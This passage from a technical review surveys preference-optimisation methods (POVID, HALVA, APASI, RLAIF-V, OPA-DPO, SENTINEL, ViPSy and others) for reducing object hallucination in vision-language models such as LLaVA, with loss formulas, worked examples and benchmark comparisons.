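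A reference answer for the car park photograph in LLaVA's instruction data might be "A black car stands in an underground car park. A man is lifting a suitcase into the boot, and a backpack lies on the floor behind him." We could make three rejected answers from it.

| Error | Change to the reference answer |
|---|---|
| Object | adds "A shopping trolley stands next to the car" |
| Attribute | "A black car" becomes "A white car" |
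| Relation | "on the floor behind him" becomes "on the roof of the car" |

All of these are deliberately plausible in a car park, because the training is meant to break the model's habit of naming things that fit the scene whether or not they are in the picture.

In the DPO loss, every word before the first edit has the same log-ratio in both answers, so the subtraction removes it. For the relation error, nearly the whole answer cancels, and the training signal comes from the words that give the backpack's position. Shared words after an edit don't cancel exactly, because the text before them differs between the two answers.

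### POVID: GPT-4V writes the errors

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) based their method, POVID, on adding errors to reference answers. They objected to pairs in which both answers come from models, since both may be wrong about the picture. They drew 17,000 items at random from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, including captions, simple questions and reasoning tasks, and treated every reference answer as correct.

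GPT-4V then wrote the rejected answers. For captions, it added objects that often appear with those in the image, and changed attributes and relations. One reference answer describes two men in a small boat, one of them watching a television. In the rejected version, the men have fishing poles, the man who was standing is sitting, and both are watching the television. For reasoning tasks, GPT-4V added mistakes to the reasoning and changed the final answer only where the mistakes required it.

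These are GPT-4V's ideas of plausible errors, and LLaVA's own may differ. POVID therefore has a second stage that adds noise to the image during training:

$$v_k = \sqrt{\bar{\xi}_k}\; v + \sqrt{1-\bar{\xi}_k}\;\epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\xi}_k$ shrinks as the number of noise steps $k$ grows. When the image is moderately noisy, the model relies more on which words usually go together. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the image shows a knife and a plate, and moderate noise makes "fork" more probable than "plate" after "there are a knife and". With too much noise, the most probable word becomes "pixel", which is useless as a training example.

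At each position in the reference answer, the model receives the noised image and the correct preceding words, and its most probable next word goes into the rejected answer. If it predicts "fork" where the reference has "plate", it still predicts the following word with "plate" as the preceding word. The rejected answer therefore contains local mistakes and may not read as a fluent sentence. The model makes new predictions as it trains, so the errors reflect its current weaknesses.

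The loss then has one chosen answer and two rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi(y_l^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_l^n \mid x^n)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^n \mid x^n)}\right)$$

Here $y_l^t$ is GPT-4V's false answer, $y_l^n$ is the list of guesses, and $x^n$ is the question with the noised image. The last term lowers the probability of the guesses given the noised image, so it helps with clean images only if the effect transfers to them. This term also breaks the derivation of DPO, in which $Z(x)$ cancels only because both answers have the same input.

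Training LLaVA-1.5-7B took about six hours on a single GPU. CHAIRs fell from 66.8% to 31.8% and CHAIRi from 12.7% to 5.4%. GPT-4V's errors alone brought CHAIRs down to 39.6%, and the noise alone to 50.4%, so the written errors had the larger effect. Scores on four general tests rose by 1.3 to 5.3 points. When Zhou and colleagues ran DPO on the same model with other preference data, CHAIRs was 44.6% with RLHF-V's human corrections and 56.3% with VLFeedback. The main results don't include coverage, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the model mentioning fewer objects.

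### HALVA: a loss on the altered phrases only

When an error is inserted into a reference answer, its exact location is known, but ordinary DPO only partly uses this information. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) paired each false phrase with the true phrase it replaced and trained their HALVA models on those phrases alone.

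Sarkar and colleagues used correct answers written mostly by Gemini Vision Pro, an older Google model, rather than answers from an instruction dataset. The model worked from images and human annotations in Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 labelled photographs. The researchers then swapped true phrases for false ones that often occur in the same settings. In a description of a skateboarder, a white shirt becomes a black dress, skateboarding becomes rollerblading and the skate park becomes a roller rink. They chose some replacements by counting which objects appear together in a large dataset, and generated others with a language model. The full set has 21,500 pairs, including about 1,500 yes-or-no questions with the answer flipped. The detailed descriptions average 71 words and 11 false phrases, a far higher density of errors than in real hallucinations.

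For $N$ altered phrases, with $p(c_i)$ the probability of the $i$-th correct phrase and $p(h_i)$ that of its false replacement, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{p(c_i)}{p(c_i)+p(h_i)}$$

Suppose the model gives "white shirt" a probability of 0.02 and "black dress" 0.01. The loss for that phrase is $-\log(2/3)$, about 0.41. If training changes the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.005, the loss falls to about 0.12. The loss equals $-\log\sigma(\log p(c_i) - \log p(h_i))$, which is the DPO formula without the reference model or $\beta$, applied to a few words.

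This term does not limit other changes to the model, so Sarkar and colleagues add a penalty on the difference between the model's word probabilities and those of a frozen copy, measured on items from the instruction data that the base model had already seen. The weight of the penalty matters a good deal. At 0.4, the setting for the 7-billion-parameter model, it captioned a painting "a house with a white porch and pink flowers". At 0.01, it repeated phrases about pink and white houses until it reached its output limit.

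HALVA reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 50.0% to 41.4%, a smaller fall than POVID's. But on AMBER, the share of answers with a false object fell from 36.4% to 32.2% while coverage rose from 51.0% to 53.0%, so the model did not improve by leaving things out. Scores on general tests stayed level or rose slightly. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA improved much less on descriptions, and its share of AMBER answers with a false object fell only from 30.5% to 30.4%.

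Scores on yes-or-no questions improved far more. The smaller model's F1 score on that part of AMBER rose from 74.7% to 83.4%, but it was 74.1% when Sarkar and colleagues left out the yes-or-no pairs. Nearly all of this gain therefore came from those pairs, which make up about 7% of the data and have the same format as the test.

They also trained a model on their pairs with HA-DPO, an earlier method that applies DPO to whole answers. Its CHAIRi was 14.6%, compared with 15.4% for the base model and 11.7% for HALVA. Pairs made by swapping phrases seem to need a loss that concentrates on the swapped phrases.

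### APASI: the model inserts its own errors

Using GPT-4V to add errors costs money, and the errors it adds differ from the ones LLaVA makes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model being trained add hallucinations to its own descriptions. Their method, APASI, uses about 23,000 images and requests from LLaVA's instruction data but ignores the reference answers. The chosen answer is the model's original description, even if it contains mistakes, and the rejected answer only has to be worse.

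To make it worse, APASI goes through four steps:

1. It lists the objects in all the descriptions and counts which ones appear together.
2. It picks about a fifth of the sentences in a description for replacement, usually one. It never picks the first, and it favours later sentences, where hallucination is more common.
3. It selects an object that often accompanies those in the remaining sentences but is missing from the description.
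4. It starts a sentence with a template such as "There is a table" and has the model finish it without the image.

For a photograph of a man holding a kite in a courtyard, the added error was a table nearby, possibly for holding the kite. Such errors resemble LLaVA's real mistakes quite closely. Lu and colleagues found that 68% of the objects LLaVA hallucinated were among the five that most often appear with an object that was actually in the image.

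APASI lowered CHAIRs on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 51.0% to 38.1%, and to 23.2% when trained with 130,000 images. The same table lists POVID at 33.6%, a reduction of about a third. POVID's own paper reported a reduction of half, but from a base of 66.8%. On Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, APASI lowered CHAIRs from 44.4% to 23.8%. The F1 score on POPE's yes-or-no questions did not improve.

The experiments with altered versions of APASI are the best evidence on what makes an inserted error useful.

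| How APASI made the rejected answer | CHAIRs |
|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 51.0% |
| Sentence about a frequent companion object | 38.1% |
| Sentence about a random object | 44.4% |
| Companion object's name swapped in, no new sentence | 49.6% |
| Sentence finished without the image, no object supplied | 66.7% |

Replacing a single word produced descriptions such as a man holding a car with long streamers, and training on them had almost no effect. This is consistent with HALVA's phrase swaps, which also did poorly under DPO. When the model was not given an object, it often wrote something true. In the courtyard example, it wrote that the kite was flying high, which Lu and colleagues count as correct. Training on such pairs made hallucination worse.

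APASI has a related weakness, even with the object supplied. It checks that the object is absent from the description, but not that it is absent from the image. LLaVA-1.5 mentions only about half the visible objects in AMBER's images, so an object that often appears with the ones it described may well be in the image too. If it is, the pair teaches the model not to mention a real object. Lu and colleagues don't report coverage scores, which would show whether this happens often enough to matter.

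### Weakening or hiding the image

Errors can also come from the model's own answers when the image is degraded or missing. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses such errors in part of its method, BPO. Its roughly 168,000 reference answers come from three instruction datasets: LLaVA-Instruct, LLaVAR (questions about images containing text) and ShareGPT-V (detailed captions by GPT-4V).

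BPO makes rejected answers in two ways. The first adds noise to the image features before the model answers. For a picture of a bear, more noise made the word "bear" less probable and "person" and "man" more probable. The second gives Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, the reference answer without the image and asks it to change details while keeping the answer "common in reality". In one of the prompt's worked examples, a black apple becomes yellow, a more usual colour for an apple.

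On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 45.9% to 31.9%. Its MM-Vet score rose from 31.7 to 36.8. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised the MM-Vet score only to 33.3, so the rejected answers contributed to the gain.

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, later tested BPO on AMBER. CHAIR fell from 7.6% to 5.0% and coverage rose from 51.8% to 58.8%, both large improvements. The share of answers with any false object fell only slightly, from 35.1% to 33.5%, probably because the BPO model mentions more objects per answer, so each answer has more chances to contain a mistake. The F1 score on POPE dropped by three points.

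Fu and colleagues' own method, HDPO, makes rejected answers in several ways. For one set of pairs, the model describes the image using only the image tokens that receive the least attention. For another, it rewrites the end of a long caption, where the text is most likely to stop matching the image. For a third, HDPO puts a false statement about the image before the question. HDPO lowered the AMBER rate to 15.8%, and coverage fell slightly to 50.2%.

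### MMPR: finishing an answer without the picture

The largest use of a hidden image is in MMPR, a dataset of about three million preference pairs for the InternVL family of open models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built it from existing datasets of questions about photographs, charts, documents, science and mathematics. For about 2.5 million of the pairs, the model tries each question up to 32 times. Attempts that match the reference answer become chosen answers, and the rest become rejected ones.

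The other 750,000 pairs come from open-ended requests, for which matching is impossible. Wang and colleagues use the model's own answer as the chosen one. To make the rejected answer, they keep the first half of the chosen answer and have the model complete it without the image. In one example, the chosen answer says that a woman is in a public park and cites the grass, trees and benches as evidence. The rejected answer also gives reasons, but the model could only have guessed them. The chosen answer may contain errors too, but it should contain fewer than the rejected one.

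The test of the procedure uses InternVL2-8B as the base model. It keeps the questions and chosen answers from RLAIF-V and changes only the rejected answers. In RLAIF-V, a model checks each claim in an answer separately. SeVa and STIC are two other methods that use corrupted images.

| Source of the rejected answers | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
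|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 18.4% | 40.6% |
| POVID | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| STIC | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| SeVa | 9.1% | 39.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3% | 32.3% |
| completion without the image | 7.6% | 31.3% |

Blind completion did about as well as claim-by-claim checking and, in a comparison of token use on science questions, used 571 tokens per pair instead of 993. The ranking below them is less certain, since POVID and blind completion differ by only about nine answers on Object HalBench. All the methods clearly beat the base model, but part of the improvement may come from the chosen answers, which are the same for every method.

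The result also depended on where the answer was cut. Keeping the first half gave 7.6% on Object HalBench, compared with 9.3% for the first quarter and 11.6% for the first three quarters. Wang and colleagues think that keeping too little makes the rejected answer obviously worse, while keeping too much leaves too little difference between the two answers for the model to learn from.

This success seems at odds with APASI's experiment, in which unguided blind sentences made LLaVA worse. The amount of text probably explains much of the difference, since a single blind sentence can easily be true or harmless, but a model writing half an answer has many chances to make a mistake. This is a guess, because the base models and chosen answers also differed.

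### Mixed preference optimisation

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning data with plain DPO, 16.4% of its answers were gibberish or repetition from which they could extract no result. They found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers had fallen, which the DPO loss permits. For example, if the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 8, the scaled margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.6, the same as if the first had risen by 2 and the second had fallen by 4.

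Their remedy, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_q + \mathcal{L}_g$$

$\mathcal{L}_p$ is the DPO loss. $\mathcal{L}_q$ judges each answer separately. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ are $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\delta$ is a running average of recent values,

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log\sigma(r_c - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - r_r)$$

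$\mathcal{L}_g$ is the ordinary instruction-training loss on the chosen answer, $-\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ divided by the answer's length. It rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable. With MPO, 0.3% of answers were unusable, but adding $\mathcal{L}_g$ alone to DPO reduced the figure to 0.4%.

Training InternVL2-8B on MMPR with this loss raised its accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, from 58.3% to 67.0%. Its MMHal-Bench score rose only from 3.3 to 3.5. Most MMPR pairs have a checkable result, so neither gain is strong evidence about the effect of blind completion alone.

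### Advantages and objections

Making rejected answers this way takes few resources. POVID needs one GPT-4V rewrite per item, and APASI needs no outside model. Making APASI's 23,000 pairs took under three hours on eight GPUs. Adding more pairs also improved APASI's results, with CHAIRs falling from 46.0% with 6,000 pairs to 38.1% with 23,000 and 23.2% with 130,000. The designer can also choose which errors to add, including errors in relations and attributes, and can focus the loss on the exact words that were changed.

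The main objection to inserting errors is that the model may never make them on its own. Lowering the probability of a sentence it would not have written does little good, which is the argument for taking both answers from the model. APASI's results partly support this objection, since inserting objects likely to appear with those in the image worked much better than inserting random ones. They also show that insertion can succeed if the errors resemble the model's own.

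Errors in LLaVA-Instruct's reference answers are a further risk. If a reference answer gives a car the wrong colour and GPT-4V happens to change it to the right one, the pair trains the model to prefer the wrong colour. A false statement in both answers does less damage because DPO largely cancels it. This may be why APASI gave the same CHAIRs, 38.1%, with reference answers as with the model's own descriptions. MPO protects less against these shared errors because $\mathcal{L}_g$ trains the model to reproduce the whole chosen answer, including its mistakes.

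The rejected answers may also be recognisable without looking at the picture. GPT-4 or GPT-4V wrote at least two thirds of BPO's chosen answers, while LLaVA or Vicuna wrote all the rejected ones, so a model could reduce the loss partly by imitating GPT-4's style. In MMPR's open-ended pairs, the chosen answers are longer, averaging 211 tokens against 171 for the rejected ones. APASI's inserted sentences all begin with one of 21 stock phrases, such as "There is a" or "In the background", so the model could learn to avoid those phrases regardless of the image. HALVA's swaps preserve length and sentence structure, which removes the most obvious cues, but an odd combination such as a man in a black dress can still reveal which version is false. The accuracy of a classifier given only the two answers would show how strong such cues are in a particular dataset.

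## Building pairs from the model's own answers

Instead of inserting errors, researchers can sample answers from the model they are about to train. They use the image and question from the instruction data but ignore the reference answer. They then have to find the hallucinations in the sampled answers.

Suppose LLaVA describes the car park photograph twice. One answer mentions a man, a suitcase and a black car. The other adds a dog waiting beside the car, which isn't in the photograph. A correction method deletes the mention of the dog from the second answer and pairs the corrected version with the original. A ranking method pairs the two unedited answers and ranks the one without the dog higher. In both cases, the rejected answer contains a mistake that LLaVA itself made.

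### Correcting answers with GPT-4

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the correction that RLHF-V's annotators did by hand. Their method, HA-DPO, uses 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have described many regions of each image. The model describes each image in detail. GPT-4 then receives the description and all the image's annotations, but not the image, and corrects any sentence that the annotations contradict.

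When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on pairs of original and corrected descriptions, its fluency declined until it repeated the same word or sentence. The descriptions differed in style as well as accuracy, since GPT-4 had written only the corrected one. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 rewrite both in a matching style without changing whether each was accurate. With three rewrites per image and about 10,000 question-and-answer pairs made from the descriptions, the dataset came to 16,000 pairs. The drawback of this method is that neither answer is still in the model's own words.

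The gains on descriptions were small. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4, an older model. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 79.8% to 81.5%. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random questions rose from 51.1% to 86.1%, but it had been answering "yes" to 98.7% of them, so it mainly learned to answer "no".

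GPT-4 also makes mistakes when checking for hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues reviewed its judgements on about 250 sentences. When it had only the Visual Genome annotations, 89% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinated. When it also had extra facts that people had written for each image, the figure was 98%. GPT-4 had only the annotations when the training data was made, so perhaps one correction in nine changed a sentence that was already right.

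### Checking one claim at a time

Ranking a model's own answers produces pairs in the same style without rewriting. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. The questions and images come from existing datasets such as COCO, VQAv2 and ShareGPT-4V.

A language model splits each answer into separate claims, leaving out opinions, and each claim becomes a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters, looks at the image and gives a probability for yes and for no. The score of an answer is

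$$S = -n_{\mathrm{rej}}$$

where $n_{\mathrm{rej}}$ is the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes". The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one.

Counting rejected claims favours short answers. An answer with one false claim out of four beats an answer with two false claims out of ten, even though its error rate is higher (25% against 20%). Yu and colleagues also tried the percentage of rejected claims, but the count gave more accurate pairs. They limit the bias by dropping pairs in which the chosen answer is too short, until chosen and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average.

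Splitting the answers matters more than the size of the judge. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs with four kinds of labels. The model started at 54.5% on Object HalBench.

| Source of the labels | Pairs that people agreed with | Object HalBench, answers with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, rating whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
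| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

The same 34-billion-parameter model was very good at judging single claims but nearly useless at judging whole answers. The comparison with GPT-4V is less direct because VLFeedback's answers come from twelve other models.

Preference pairs also become outdated as training changes the errors the model makes. RLAIF-V therefore runs four rounds of 4,000 instructions each, sampling new answers from the latest model in every round. On a machine with eight GPUs, collecting the data took 48 hours and training took six.

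After four rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned a false object in 10.5% of its Object HalBench answers, a relative fall of 81%. On the 146 answers that people check for every type of hallucination, the rate fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, a relative fall of only 34%. Most of the remaining mistakes must therefore be of kinds that Object HalBench does not count. The trained model did at least as well as its judge, which had hallucination rates of 12.6% and 53.4% on the two tests. This is possible because checking one claim, such as whether a clock reads 11:20, is easier than writing a whole description without a mistake.

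The judge may not need to be stronger than the model being trained, either. When OmniLMM labelled its own answers, its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench and from 52.7% to 35.6% on the human-checked answers.

### Image-text similarity and object detectors

Scorers that need less compute can replace the vision-language judge. In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) rank captions with CLIP, a network trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The closer a caption's vector is to the image's, the higher the caption ranks. They took the images from the instruction data of MobileVLM-v2, a family of small vision-language models, and had those models write captions from five different prompts. They removed low-scoring captions, and also long ones, because CLIP was trained mostly on short text. For each remaining image, they kept the pair of captions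 with the largest difference in score, provided the two were similar in length. They used a language model to add questions with true and false answers, which brought the total to 750,000 pairs.

Ouali and colleagues first tested whether CLIP could detect hallucinations. They had GPT-4 insert errors into 1,000 good captions and kept the false captions to which LLaVA-1.5 assigned a higher probability than the true ones. The errors were added objects, altered attributes and altered relations. CLIP ranked the true caption higher in 83% of cases when the error was an added object, but in only 59% for the error type with the lowest score, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

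Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the pairs cut the share of AMBER answers with a false object from 36.4% to 16.6%. The MobileVLM models already had rates of around 10%. After training, the rate rose by about two points for the two smaller models and barely changed for the largest, but all three improved on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

The choice of CLIP model also mattered. With a smaller version, closely related to the image encoder inside the models being trained, the smallest MobileVLM's combined AMBER score fell from 81.4 before training to 79.8. With the best version, it rose to 85.3. A scorer that processes images much as the model does may well miss the same errors.

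*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* uses the CHAIR metric itself to score answers, in a method called CHAIR-DPO. The method takes the 665,000 items of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, discards the reference answers and samples two new ones for each item. An object detector lists what is in the image, and any COCO object that an answer mentions but the detector did not find counts as false. The answer with the lower CHAIRi is the preferred one. The method discards ties, which leaves 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

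With $\beta = 0.2$, CHAIRs on COCO images fell from 50.6% to 14.4% and the Object HalBench rate from 47.4% to 8.6%. These tests somewhat overstate the improvement because they count the same 80 kinds of object that the training rewarded. On AMBER, which is more independent, the share of answers with a false object still fell from 35.0% to 14.7%, or to 18.4% with a weaker setting, $\beta = 0.5$.

The detector checks only whether an object is present. If two answers differ only in whether they call a car black or white, they score the same and the pair drops out as a tie. If the detector misses an object that the model correctly mentions, that object counts as a hallucination.

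### Can DPO learn answers that the model would not write?

Correction and ranking may produce different results because ranked answers are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained would produce them with appreciable probability, while corrected answers may not be. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that this difference is decisive and that DPO can hardly learn from off-policy chosen answers.

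Their argument begins with the KL term in the objective that DPO optimises:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose GPT-4V writes a correction that the reference model gives almost no probability. If the trained model gives it a fixed positive probability, the fraction inside the logarithm and the resulting penalty both grow without limit as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ approaches zero, so no finite reward can outweigh the penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on this objective can "never" learn such an answer.

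The limit is correct, but a language model doesn't reach it. It computes the probability of each word with an exponential function, which is always above zero, so every answer has some probability and every penalty is finite. Take an answer of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −100 under the reference model, and suppose training raises its probability to 1%. If the other answers keep their relative probabilities, the KL term is

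$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 100) + 0.99 \times \log 0.99 \approx 0.94$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.09, which a modest reward can outweigh. Making the answer nearly certain would raise the penalty to about 10, which is large but finite.

Long answers also make the boundary between on-policy and off-policy hard to draw. Yang and colleagues define an answer as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, so almost any long answer falls below a fixed threshold, even one the model has just written. The average log-probability per token is a more useful measure, and it changes gradually.

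Their other, stronger argument concerns the gradient. The DPO loss depends on how much the answers' log-probabilities change from the reference model, whatever their starting values. Suppose a foreign answer of 100 tokens begins with a log-probability of −200 and training raises it to −150. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no change in the rejected answer's log-probability, the margin is now 5, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. Training on this pair has practically stopped, although the model is still very unlikely to write the answer.

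Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. After ordinary DPO, the average log-probability of the revised answers had hardly changed, which supports the claim that DPO doesn't teach the model to write the corrections. The pairs may still be useful, because the rejected answers are the model's own, and DPO can make their errors less likely.

### OPA-DPO: making the corrections probable first

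The remedy of Yang and colleagues, called on-policy alignment or OPA-DPO, changes the model before DPO begins. It has four steps:

1. The model answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the question, the answer and a reference answer. It grades each sentence for hallucination and revises the false ones as little as possible.
3. Ordinary supervised training on the revised answers and the reference answers makes both more probable.
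4. DPO starts from this new model, which also serves as the reference model. The revised and reference answers are the chosen ones, and the model's original answers are the rejected ones.

The loss also includes a comparison with distorted images and a term that stops the chosen answers from becoming less probable. The whole procedure uses 4,800 items, but preparing them took more work than that number suggests. The reference answers are chosen answers from the RLAIF-V dataset, so another model had already sampled and checked them.

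Yang and colleagues tested the steps separately, which gives the best evidence on their own claim.

| Training | 7B: AMBER | 7B: Object HalBench | 13B: AMBER | 13B: Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (LLaVA-1.5) | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| DPO without the supervised step | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| supervised step only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| both | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

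The figures are shares of answers with a false object. Combining the two steps is clearly best, but DPO without the supervised step also worked, which seems inconsistent with "never". For the smaller model, DPO alone cut the Object HalBench rate by 59% in relative terms, slightly more than the 54% cut from DPO after the supervised step. On AMBER, each step alone lowered the rate by about 12 points and the two together lowered it by 23, as if their effects were independent.

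The larger model fits the theory better. DPO cut its AMBER rate by only 14% on its own, but by 40% after the supervised step. Part of DPO's success without the supervised step may also come from the distorted images or from the RLAIF-V answers, which are probably closer to LLaVA's own writing than GPT-4V's revisions are.

The supervised step probably helped because minimal revisions, unlike full descriptions, mostly keep to what the model's own answer already covered. Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's long descriptions had made RLHF-V's model hallucinate much more.

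OPA-DPO also made the 7-billion-parameter model more cautious. Its coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. Its accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered yes less often.

Other experiments support a weaker version of the claim. Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in sampled pairs with RLHF-V's human corrections, which were more accurate. After training on these pairs, LLaVA's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 25.7%, compared with 10.1% with the sampled answers. Both rates were far lower than without training. The human corrections differed from the rejected answers in style, which may account for part of the gap.

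On-policy pairs seem to be more effective, but DPO can also work very well with data from another model. Pairs that OmniLMM had written and labelled reduced hallucination in LLaVA and two other models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. In CLIP-DPO, LLaVA improved sharply after training on captions that MobileVLM had written.

### Checking each sentence as the model writes it

A mistake early in a description tends to lead to more. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found that removing hallucinated objects from a description's second sentence made them less likely in later sentences. Their method, SENTINEL, therefore builds its pairs sentence by sentence.

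In SENTINEL, the model proposes several next sentences at each point in a description. A parser extracts the objects they mention, and two detectors search the image for them. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. SENTINEL ignores objects they disagree on. A sentence with only real objects becomes the chosen answer, and one with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected answer. The chosen sentence is then added to the description, and the model proposes the next one.

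The loss is ordinary DPO, with the description generated so far added to the input. Because the chosen and rejected answers are single sentences, the training signal is concentrated near the mistake. Pairs of whole descriptions would also train the model on every harmless difference in wording.

Training on 8,600 pairs cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER. Scores on general tests stayed level or rose slightly. The accuracy of the preceding text made a clear difference. The Object HalBench rate was 14.3% when Peng and colleagues continued each description with a hallucinated sentence, and 8.6% when they used whatever the model would normally write.

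They also had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in every pair, so the wording was no longer the model's own. The Object HalBench rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, a difference of one or two answers out of 300. The score on MM-Vet, the broad test of abilities, fell from 32.6 to 31.3, close to the base model's 31.1. Here the wording mattered little for hallucination, perhaps because the rewritten sentences still contained the model's own mistakes.

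### Guiding the samples with generated images

Sampling alone doesn't make the model rely more on the image. It may write eight descriptions that all draw on the same language prior. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, June 2026) introduces ViPSy, which tries to give the model better evidence before it answers.

The model first writes eight captions of a photograph, and an image generator draws a new picture from each. A large judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the original and lists the objects they share. If a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, the generator will probably draw one, but the dog should not appear on the list. The judge merges the eight lists into one, which serves as a visual cue. The model then describes the photograph eight more times with the cue in its prompt, and the judge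 picks the best-supported and worst-supported descriptions as the pair.

DPO uses only the original photograph and question as input, without the cue. The trained model therefore has to produce the better description unaided, and it needs no generated images after training.

Nam and Jeong compared the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. ViPSy used 7,000 pairs.

| Method | Object HalBench, answers with a false object | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER, answers with a false object |
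|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 51.3% | 7.9% | 36.8% |
| HA-DPO | 39.0% | 6.6% | 30.9% |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6% | 2.9% | 15.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 8.6% | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| SENTINEL | 5.3% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| ViPSy | 4.0% | 1.8% | 9.6% |

Scores from different teams' tables are hard to compare. RLAIF-V's Object HalBench rate is 8.6% in this table, 7.8% in Peng and colleagues' table, 10.5% in its own paper and 16.0% in Yang and colleagues' table. The gap between ViPSy and SENTINEL on that test is much smaller than this spread, though ViPSy's lead on AMBER is larger. Nam and Jeong do not report coverage, so the table cannot show whether ViPSy's descriptions also leave more out.

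The generated images contribute less than ViPSy's design suggests. The average of five hallucination scores fell from 25.2 for the base model to 3.7 with full ViPSy. Ordinary sampling with a strong judge and no cue lowered it to 7.1, achieving more than four fifths of that improvement. Using cropped versions of the photograph as the cue, with no image generator, lowered it to 4.8.

The source of the descriptions mattered far more. Nam and Jeong kept the cue and had other models write both answers in each pair. The average was 11.2 with descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 15.6 with GPT-5 mini and 16.0 with Qwen3-VL-30B. This is the clearest support for on-policy data among these experiments, because the other models were stronger than LLaVA, yet training on their answers helped LLaVA less than training on its own did. The result also contradicts "never" again, since even the worst of the three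 cut the base model's score by more than a third.

ViPSy helped newer models less. It lowered the same average from 9.5 to 8.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a 14% relative reduction) and from 8.7 to 6.8 for InternVL3.5-8B (22%), compared with an 85% reduction for LLaVA.

### Mistakes that every sample contains

A ranking method can learn about a mistake only if one answer contains it and the other doesn't. If the model makes a given mistake in a share $p$ of its samples, two independent samples differ on it with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 50% for a mistake that appears in half the samples but only 9.5% for one that appears in 95% of them, so the model's most persistent errors supply few useful pairs.

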